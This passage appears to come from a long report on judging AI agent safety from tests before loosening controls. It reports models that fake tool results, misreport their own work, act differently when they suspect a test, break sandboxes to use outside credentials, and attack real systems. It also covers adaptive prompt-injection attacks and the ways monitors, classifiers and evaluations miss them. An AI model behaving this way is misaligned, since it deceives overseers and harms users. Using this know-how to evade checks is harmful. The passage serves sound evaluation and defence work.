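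Of these methods, the one in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) is the closest to a developer's decision. The researchers trained a model to write code that compares two secret, password-like tokens without leaking information through its running time. Typically, neither the original model nor the retrained one failed in 2,000 runs. A count of zero does not establish the failure rate, so testers could not tell whether the training had helped.

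The method reverses the effect of the training and continues past that point until failures become common. It then measures the altered model's failure rate and uses it to estimate the real model's rate. With about 1,000 graded runs for each measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. The worst underestimate was about an eighth of the counted rate.

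These methods could replace "no failures in 2,000 runs" with a usable estimate for a known situation. They require access to the model's internal workings or exact output probabilities, which outside testers often lack. The experiments also used fixed prompts and short outputs, not agents that act through tools over many steps. A developer could use the methods to estimate how often the clean-up agent fails in a particular folder, but would still have to work out which folders to test.

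### Adding prior knowledge to the test

An engineer might object that people judge a system not only by test counts but also by how it works, how its predecessors performed and what its surroundings prevent it from doing. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results by expressing it as a prior probability, then updating that probability according to the results.

Suppose engineers have inspected the clean-up agent's sandbox and are 90% sure that it has no flaw. If it has one, they expect the agent to get out in 1% of runs. They then complete 300 runs without an escape. A flawed sandbox would produce such a result with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The updated probability of a flaw is:

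(0.1 × 0.049) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.049) ≈ 0.5%

The rule of three alone would give only an upper bound of 1% on the escape rate. Combined with the engineers' knowledge, the same 300 runs support 99.5% confidence that the sandbox has no such flaw. A sceptic who initially put the chance of a flaw at 50% would still put it at 4.7% after the runs.

The result depends heavily on how often the flaw lets the agent out. If it did so in only 1 run in 10,000, the test would still have a 97% chance of coming back clean, and a clean result would lower the engineers' probability of a flaw only from 10% to 9.7%. Almost all of their confidence would come from the inspection.

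Littlewood and Strigini accept the Bayesian approach but show that it cannot replace missing evidence. An observer who tests a program for a thousand hours and concludes that it will probably run for a million must essentially have believed this before the test. A developer's good track record also helps less than people expect. If its last ten agents all met a safety target, and nothing else is known, the next one has about a 92% chance of meeting it. Even that estimate holds only if the next agent is as similar to the earlier ones as they were to each other, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure such similarity in software.

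Strong priors are easiest to defend for simple, enforced limits. Engineers can inspect the code that makes a folder read-only or caps an agent's daily refunds, and similar mechanisms have been used for years. Nobody can inspect a language model in the same way to confirm that it will always recognise which old files a program still needs, so a developer that claims such mistakes are very rare has to rely mainly on the tests.

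## Whether test conditions resemble real use

A confidence bound applies only to cases like those in the test, so its practical value depends on how closely the test resembles real use. Developers often write test cases themselves or reuse requests that have caused trouble before. Researchers at OpenAI used a more direct method, taking conversations that users had already had with one model and having the next model write the replies.

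Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe this method, called deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). Their study is among the strongest evidence that tests can predict behaviour in use, because they checked their forecasts against real conversations after each release.

### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.

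2. The candidate model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next reply.

3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.

4. AI graders with fixed instructions count how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast for real use.

5. If OpenAI releases the model, the same graders examine its real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

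Testing a model on difficult requests shows how badly it can behave, but not how often users will encounter that behaviour. The share of bad replies to a random sample of real requests is an estimate of the rate in actual use.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, they improved their method after the release but fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use. These are six of the 20 results, as rates per 100,000 replies:

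| Misbehaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Knowingly presenting false information as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
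| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows that GPT-5.4 misreported its tools' results about three times as often as its predecessor, and that the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly.

Developers often need to know whether a new model will behave better or worse than the old one. For nine kinds of forbidden content, the researchers could compare their simulation's forecasts with an older OpenAI test built from real requests that had provoked bad replies. Over three releases, the rate of forbidden content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the older test in 7 (54%). The gap was smaller across all 27 cases, including those with minor changes, where the simulation was right in 20 and the older test in 16.

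Predicting the size of a rate is harder. Most forecasts fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. If a developer will accept 25 bad replies per 100,000 and the forecast is 10, an error of up to fivefold means the real rate could be anywhere from 2 to 50. The forecast would be good grounds for a limited trial, but it would not show that the real rate is 25 or lower.

### Where the forecasts failed

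The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the software in the simulation and the software in ChatGPT. They estimate that without these differences, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since addressed what they think was the main cause. However, they could measure the error only by comparing the forecast with real use, after the model was public.

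The forecasts for GPT-5.4 also tended to be too low, which is the more dangerous error. Twelve of the 20 were too low, seven were too high and one matched the real rate. None of the high forecasts was more than about 1.5 times the real rate, but three of the low ones were off by a factor of three or more. If a developer had multiplied every forecast by five to be safe, only the real rate of calculator hacking would have exceeded the adjusted forecast.

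The simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, which takes far less work. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour: 8 of the 11 whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which the developer cannot know for certain before release.

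Auditing a sample of conversations can find problems that nobody has thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have revealed it before the model's release. This is only one success, however, and the behaviour was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

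The main study's larger limitation for this subject is that it did not examine agents at work. It left out traffic from the coding agent Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise customers and programmers using OpenAI's API. It also excluded conversations with attached files and examined only one reply at a time. The 92% figure therefore applies to what ChatGPT writes to people, and gives little indication of how well the method would predict an agent's mistaken deletions.

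### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because each step depends on the state of files and services at the time. To replay a session of the clean-up agent, its developer needs the folder as it was that day. The developer also can't run an untested agent on the user's real files, since the test might cause the harm it was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues tried to get around this in a separate experiment with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. A second AI model simulated the tools, producing a plausible result whenever the agent issued a command. The researchers gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to some network services.

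Another model judged the simulator's realism by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and picking the one it thought was real. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

The result makes realistic tests of coding agents look feasible, but a convincing simulation may still give wrong failure rates. Encouragingly, when the researchers replayed sessions with the model that had originally produced them, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real work. They also made forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, but did not report how these compared with its later behaviour. All the sessions came from employees of an AI company, and the researchers had the full code. Other customers may work very differently.

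Outside auditors also lack access to a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. That would be useful for a rough check on a chatbot, but the researchers did not test public data as a substitute for private records of agents' work.

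### When relaxing the control changes the conversations

Deployment simulation depends on future conversations resembling past ones. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on it when a model gains substantially new abilities or permissions. Relaxing a control often gives a model such abilities or permissions.

Suppose the clean-up agent's developer replays last month's sessions to decide whether to drop the approval prompt. Users could refuse a deletion and explain what they wanted, so those sessions contain corrections that would no longer happen. Users also had to stay at the keyboard and may have avoided large jobs. Without the prompt, they might give the agent a whole drive to clean and leave it unattended. The replayed sessions would be a good guide to how a new model behaves under the old control, but a poor one to how people would use the agent without it.

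In a staged release, sessions from the first users to work without the prompt can supply the missing data for testing the next model.

### What a model does when it suspects a test

A model may recognize or suspect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves differently as a result, even a test with realistic tasks can mislead.

Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use. They had a separate copy of the model read each record and judge whether it came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for explicit statements that its behaviour was being tested, and for what they call metagaming, or reasoning about how its work would be checked or scored.

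| Source of the records | Judged to be a test | Mentioned a test of its behaviour | Contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 27% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

Ordinary tests are easy to spot. The judging model relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Conversations from real users contain few such clues, so deployment simulation, which draws on them, is harder to recognise as a test. However, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, and even if it does, it may not behave differently.

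A low failure rate in testing is ambiguous if the agent may have been more careful because it suspected a test. The clean-up agent deleted a needed file in 2 of 1,000 test runs, or 0.2%. Suppose it suspected a test in 900 of those runs and took special care in them, and both failures occurred in the other 100. Its failure rate without suspicion is then 2%. If real folders never make it suspect a test, users will experience ten times the failure rate that the developer measured.

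If no failures occur in the runs where the agent suspects a test, the failure rate without suspicion is:

measured failure rate ÷ (1 − share of runs with suspicion)

In the worst case, the agent fails only when it does not suspect a test. Its failure rate without suspicion is then twice the measured rate if it suspects a test half the time, and 25 times the measured rate if it suspects one 96% of the time. If suspicion does not change the agent's behavior, the measured rate needs no correction. The failure rate alone cannot show which case applies.

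The developer can check whether suspecting a test changes the agent's behavior by keeping the task the same and varying the clues that it is a test. For example, the agent could clean up two copies of a folder, one with realistic file names and one labelled as a test. If it fails equally often in both, the developer has some reason to trust the measured failure rate. If it fails more often in the realistic folder, the original test understated the failure rate. This method is better than comparing runs in which the agent did and did not suspect a test, because suspicion may be more common in strange or dramatic scenarios, where agents also tend to err.

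A clean result is hardest to interpret when the test concerns deliberate misconduct, because a model with something to hide has the most reason to behave well when observed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, though two of the models could tell a test from real deployment. The result makes frequent, careless sabotage unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that would sabotage research only when it was sure nobody was testing it.

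### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, has a low failure rate and high evaluation awareness. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it shares an underlying model with the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2, which has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded whether it used files or credentials, such as passwords, from outside the sandbox. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour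 in real use harder to predict.

AISI separately tested a pre-release version. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Anthropic's 3.1% comes from counting actions in a weakened sandbox, whereas AISI's 96% comes from a different test and measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test. The 96% can't be used to correct the 3.1%, because the model may have been more or less suspicious in Anthropic's sandbox. A model that considers whether it is being tested also may not conclude that it is, or behave better as a result.

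For its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. It found these signs in 43% of the records from its automated behaviour audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema (2026). An influenced choice might be a harmless remark that the task looks artificial, or a decision not to take a password. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

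Of the two newer models, Opus 5.5 scored lower on awareness but used outside files or credentials about as often as Mythos 5.2, so Mythos 5.2's greater awareness does not appear to have made much difference. This is weak evidence, because it compares only two models and the awareness scores come from a different set of scenarios. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

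A developer that wants to loosen a sandbox needs to know whether the rate fell from 39% to 3.1% because of better training or because the model could tell it was being tested. Much of the improvement should carry over to real work if training caused it, but the rate could rise again among real users if awareness did. The drop is good evidence that something changed, and a reasonable basis for further testing with fewer clues that the model is in a test. The sandbox limits the damage either way, so the developer has good reason to keep it until the cause is clearer.

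Counts of evaluation awareness may be too low when they depend on what a model writes down. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

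### Correct work with unsafe data handling

Tests can also miss failures because they measure the wrong outcome. In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al.), a study of how three agents handle private data in ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. The 12 tasks included arranging a meeting, handling a refund and writing a public help page. Each institute built its own version of the tools and ran each task ten times with each agent, for a total of 720 runs. An AI grader gave separate scores for whether the agent did the job correctly and whether it handled the data safely.

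In one task, a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which the company keeps secret. In Singapore's tests, two of the three agents met every criterion for correct work in every run, so a developer that measured only task completion would have given them perfect scores, but neither agent handled the data fully safely in any run.

An agent's report of its own work can be just as misleading. In the refund task, an agent found internal warnings in the customer's file and correctly noted that it must not reveal them. It then listed the warnings in its message to the customer and reported that it had kept them private. A grader that read only the agent's report would have marked the run safe.

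The opposite mistake is to count an agent as safe when it never reached the risky step. For example, an agent that fails to send an email cannot leak anything in it. In such cases, the institutes marked the affected safety criteria "not applicable" and left them out of the safety score. In Korea's runs of its own tasks, 19% of the criteria were not applicable for one agent. Counting these as passes would have made the least capable agent look safer than it was.

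The share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe depended partly on which institute ran the test:

| Agent | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 15% | 21% | 20% |
| B | 58% | 35% | 36% | 32% |
| C | 23% | 27% | 19% | 18% |

On Singapore's tasks, Agent B fully succeeded in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's environment but only 21 of 60 in Korea's. It handled data safely almost every time in both, so the gap came from how often it did the work correctly. The institutes had agreed on the tasks and criteria but built the tools and simulated users separately. With a pass mark of 50%, the agent would have passed in Singapore's environment and failed in Korea's. The results were much closer for the other two agents, so the environment doesn't always matter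 this much, but a developer who tests in only one can't tell whether it does.

An AI model played the user in these tests, and it sometimes left that role. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, it began acting as the assistant. In a flight-booking task, the simulated user once confirmed a reservation that did not exist, and the agent proceeded as if the booking were real. The institutes reduced such errors by giving the simulated user more details about its situation.

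The agents rarely mentioned being in a simulation, and only in the flight-booking task. In one of those runs, the booking site failed to open. The agent concluded it was in a demonstration, made up a reservation and started adding the flights to the user's calendar. Suspecting a test made the agent less careful, so evaluation awareness can also make a measured failure rate too high.

### Disagreements over grading

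Human reviewers checked about a tenth of the runs. They agreed with the AI grader on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's sample and 390 of 408 in Korea's. Most disagreements were about how to interpret a criterion rather than what the agent had done.

For example, one task asked the agent to summarise a list of reported software problems and remove any sensitive data. The agent read only the titles, so it never saw the sensitive data. The AI grader rated this as safe handling and described it as an effective protective measure. The human reviewer decided that the run had not tested whether the agent could remove sensitive data.

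Agreement on 99% of criteria is enough to show that an agent often leaks data, but not that failures are very rare. If the clean-up agent fails in 0.2% of runs and the grader misjudges 1% of all runs, the grader's mistakes outnumber the agent's failures by five to one. The developer would need people to check every run the grader marks as a failure and a large sample of those it marks as safe.

Grading errors also add up within a run. Singapore's reviewers disputed the grades on only three criteria, but each was in a different run, so about one run in twelve contained a disputed grade.

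### Agents that work in teams

A developer may test a single agent and then deploy several together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams of agents can act less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring problems or passing them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the others. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

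Suppose the clean-up agent's developer adds a second agent that lists old files, leaving the first to delete them. Each agent may have passed its own test, but each may now rely on the other to check whether a program still needs the files, so neither does. The developer therefore has to test the two together, with the roles and instructions they will have in use.

### Isolated tests that reached real systems

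A bounded evaluation is supposed to keep its effects inside the test, but several cybersecurity tests in 2026 did not. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

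In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The test instructions described the environment to Claude as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. Anthropic missed the fourth case in its first search, of about 141,000 records, because it had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious.

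AISI's July incident had a different cause, because the testers had deliberately given the models internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The worst case was an attempted attack on a real software project. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. The model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so this rate does not predict how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

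In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

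Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation, because in the original incident the model acted on the belief that nobody real was involved, and the people were real. A developer that excluded such actions would report a lower failure rate and miss the serious danger that an agent might mistake a customer's live system for a test.

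The incidents also show that an agent in a "bounded" evaluation may be able to reach more than the testers intended. A developer that cites such an evaluation should be able to show that the boundary held, using separate evidence such as network traffic records and an inspection of the environment before the test. Without this evidence, the developer cannot be sure that the test was safe to run or that its grader examined everything the agent did.

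AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. Before resuming most of its testing, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. Restricting that access makes a test safer but also less like the situation it is meant to predict. Testers can partly compensate by simulating the outside world, as OpenAI did for its coding agent, but they have to show that the simulation is accurate enough.

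## Attackers who adapt after release

A realistic test can underestimate how often an agent will fail once somebody wants it to fail. If an unusual folder layout leads the clean-up agent to delete a needed file, users run into the problem only as often as that layout occurs, but an attacker who discovers it can create the layout in every folder they can reach.

If testers try 1,000 planted instructions and only one works, but works every time, the attack success rate is 0.1%. An attacker who finds that instruction will use only that one, and nearly every later attempt will succeed. The chance that somebody successfully attacks a particular user also depends on how many people are searching for a working instruction, how long they keep trying and what they could gain.

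The same caution applies to OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules, succeeded about 0.05% of the time, compared with 3.77% for prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's tests, not the probability of a breach in real use.

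Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to attack an email agent failed. By the rule of three, the success rate would be below 0.05% if future attackers resembled those who had already tried. Willison thinks training has made prompt injection much harder. He still advises against using agents where an attack could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't mean the next attacker will fail.

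### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Testers prepare a fixed attack set in advance and run it unchanged, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 12 recent defences. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences against prompt injection, the rate rose from as little as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones.

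Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and tested each defence by itself. They showed that determined attackers could break these defences, but not how often criminals would.

Large public competitions also let attackers adapt. The security company Gray Swan reports that in an early competition run with AISI, every model failed many times, and the most robust had an attack success rate of 1.47%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

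Only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so the participants were not running out of ideas. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. For Opus 4.5, a rerun attack was therefore about 100 times as likely to work as an average attempt during the search. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked 44–81% of the time against the other models, so attackers may be able to develop an attack on one company's model and use it on another's.

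Participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. But they could not continue an attack over several exchanges.

### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

Since 2025, developers have made their models more robust and begun to test them against adaptive attackers. Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. In July 2026, according to Anthropic, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5 and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

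Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. In September, Anthropic published results for both versions. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. The last column gives results with added probes, which screen material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
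|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Both attackers were tested on the same scenarios, but the stronger one succeeded about 34 times as often against Opus 5. A developer that had relaxed a control because of the lower success rate would have been relying partly on the weakness of the attacker used in the test.

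These rates do not predict how often real attacks would succeed. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, and Anthropic calls the stronger one a stress test. In the September tests, separate safeguards also sent many requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, but that attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 directly.

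### Success by number of attempts

Gray Swan also maintains a fixed benchmark built from attacks in its competitions. It estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts:

| Model | Version of the test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
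| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | Not given | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | Not given | 20.0% |

The benchmark grew from 1,130 attacks in July to 1,804 in September. The two versions contain different attacks, so only results from the same month are comparable. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts more than doubled between the two versions, probably because the attacks had changed.

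Earlier models did much worse, though on different tests. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface, without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A good result in one kind of work is therefore weak grounds for relaxing controls in another.

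If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would give an attacker a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts. Gray Swan measured 63%, probably because some scenarios resist most of the attacks in the set, so repeating similar attacks adds little. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than these figures suggest, but a developer who blocks attackers after three attempts would reduce their chance of success.

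### Apollo Research's test of auto mode

A developer can also fix weaknesses that testers find. As part of a two-week pilot, Apollo Research tested auto mode's classifier with artificial attacks covering broad failures, data leaks and threats to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects.

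Apollo then ran the new version of the classifier on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across the shared and held-out sets combined fell from 12% to 7%.

If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks and the update caught half of those, 60 would still succeed. If the update also missed 2% of the 880 attacks that the old version caught, about 18 more would succeed, for a total of 78. The miss rate would fall from 12% to 7.8%, but an attacker who kept a list of failed attacks could try them again after the update and find some that now work.

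The classifier's improvement carried over to held-out attacks from the same testers, which is good evidence that it had not merely learned to recognise the attacks Anthropic had received. But the held-out set is fixed, so it cannot show how the classifier would fare against somebody who studied the new version and designed attacks around it. For a decision about relaxing controls, the result is mainly useful for showing that a known type of weakness can be fixed.

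Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) warns that although a monitor needs enough context to judge an action, too much can expose it to prompt injection. A developer that gives a monitor more information should therefore retest its resistance to injection as well as its miss rate. Apollo Research expects to repeat such red-teaming exercises when developers release new monitors or when models become riskier.

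### Why a default attracts attackers

The more widely a safeguard is used, the more effort attackers will put into defeating it. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to develop, works on 1% of the agents it reaches, and earns the attacker $100 each time it works. If it reaches 5,000 agents, it earns $5,000 and is not worth developing. If it reaches 500,000, it earns $500,000, even though the safeguard is just as strong.

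Prompt injection suits this kind of mass attack because one email or web page can reach many agents. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. An attack designed to defeat auto mode would reach many more people now that auto mode is the default in Claude Code than it would have when the mode was optional. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

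The earlier break-even calculation for auto mode used a fixed miss rate. Attackers drawn to a popular default could raise both the number of dangerous attempts and the miss rate. Auto mode may still be safer than prompts that people approve out of habit, but its advantage could shrink after release even if the software stays the same.

A developer can prompt some of this effort before a safeguard becomes the default by paying people to find successful attacks. Anthropic has run such a bounty for earlier models, but in July it was still setting one up for Opus 5. A reward cannot reproduce every criminal's incentives, but if skilled attackers fail despite being offered a large reward, that is better evidence that the safeguard works than a failure by people with little to gain.

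### A new attack after the default changed

According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a new attack within two weeks of auto mode becoming the default. The attack succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs in small samples of five, whereas no attack had succeeded in the commissioned test.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older model and counted how many worked on newer ones. Rehberger looked for an attack that worked on Opus 5 in auto mode, then counted how reliably it did so. His percentages leave out any earlier attack ideas that failed. If only one in 1,000 possible attacks works, a random selection of 72 will probably include none that work.

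Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Even 15% is far above the rate someone would expect if they treated the commissioned test's result as a limit on all attacks. That test had been reasonable evidence that auto mode resisted many known attacks, but after Rehberger's report nobody could use it to argue that such attacks almost never succeed.

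According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that auto mode relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Rehberger argues that real protection has to come from isolating the agent and controlling its network access.

### Limiting the damage from successful attacks

Developers can keep harm low even though some attacks will succeed. The expected harm from an attack is roughly the number of agents it reaches, multiplied by its success rate and the damage per success. Quick fixes reduce the number of agents reached, layered safeguards reduce the success rate, and limited permissions reduce the damage per success.

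Auto mode's layers make attacks less likely to succeed. In September, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios against Fable 5.1. Twenty-nine attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode. The test was limited because Anthropic had developed the attacks against a different model, Opus 4.7. Probes also cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, but that attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. This extra layer would help most against attackers who get only a few attempts.

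Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently. But an adaptive attacker can look for attacks that defeat both, so a developer needs to test the layers together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

A quick fix is most useful when an attack spreads gradually. If an attack reaches 10,000 agents a day, stopping it after two days instead of 30 spares 280,000 agents. But the developer has to notice the attack first, and the successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition generally left no sign in the agent's reply to the user.

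Limited permissions reduce the damage an attack can do even when the model, the probes and the classifier all fail. If the clean-up agent works in an isolated folder with a backup, a successful injection might make it delete files but could not make it send them to anyone. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text from controlling their actions, because training alone has not stopped attacks.

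### Relaxations that these defences support

Limited permissions support dropping the confirmation prompt before deletions in that isolated folder, even if strangers wrote some of the files. They also support letting the shop's agent pay small refunds without approval, as long as a daily limit is enforced.

When an agent works on trusted material, layered safeguards can also justify replacing routine prompts with an automatic check, provided the sandbox stays in place. The sandbox limits the damage when an attack gets through, so a low attack success rate does not justify removing it.

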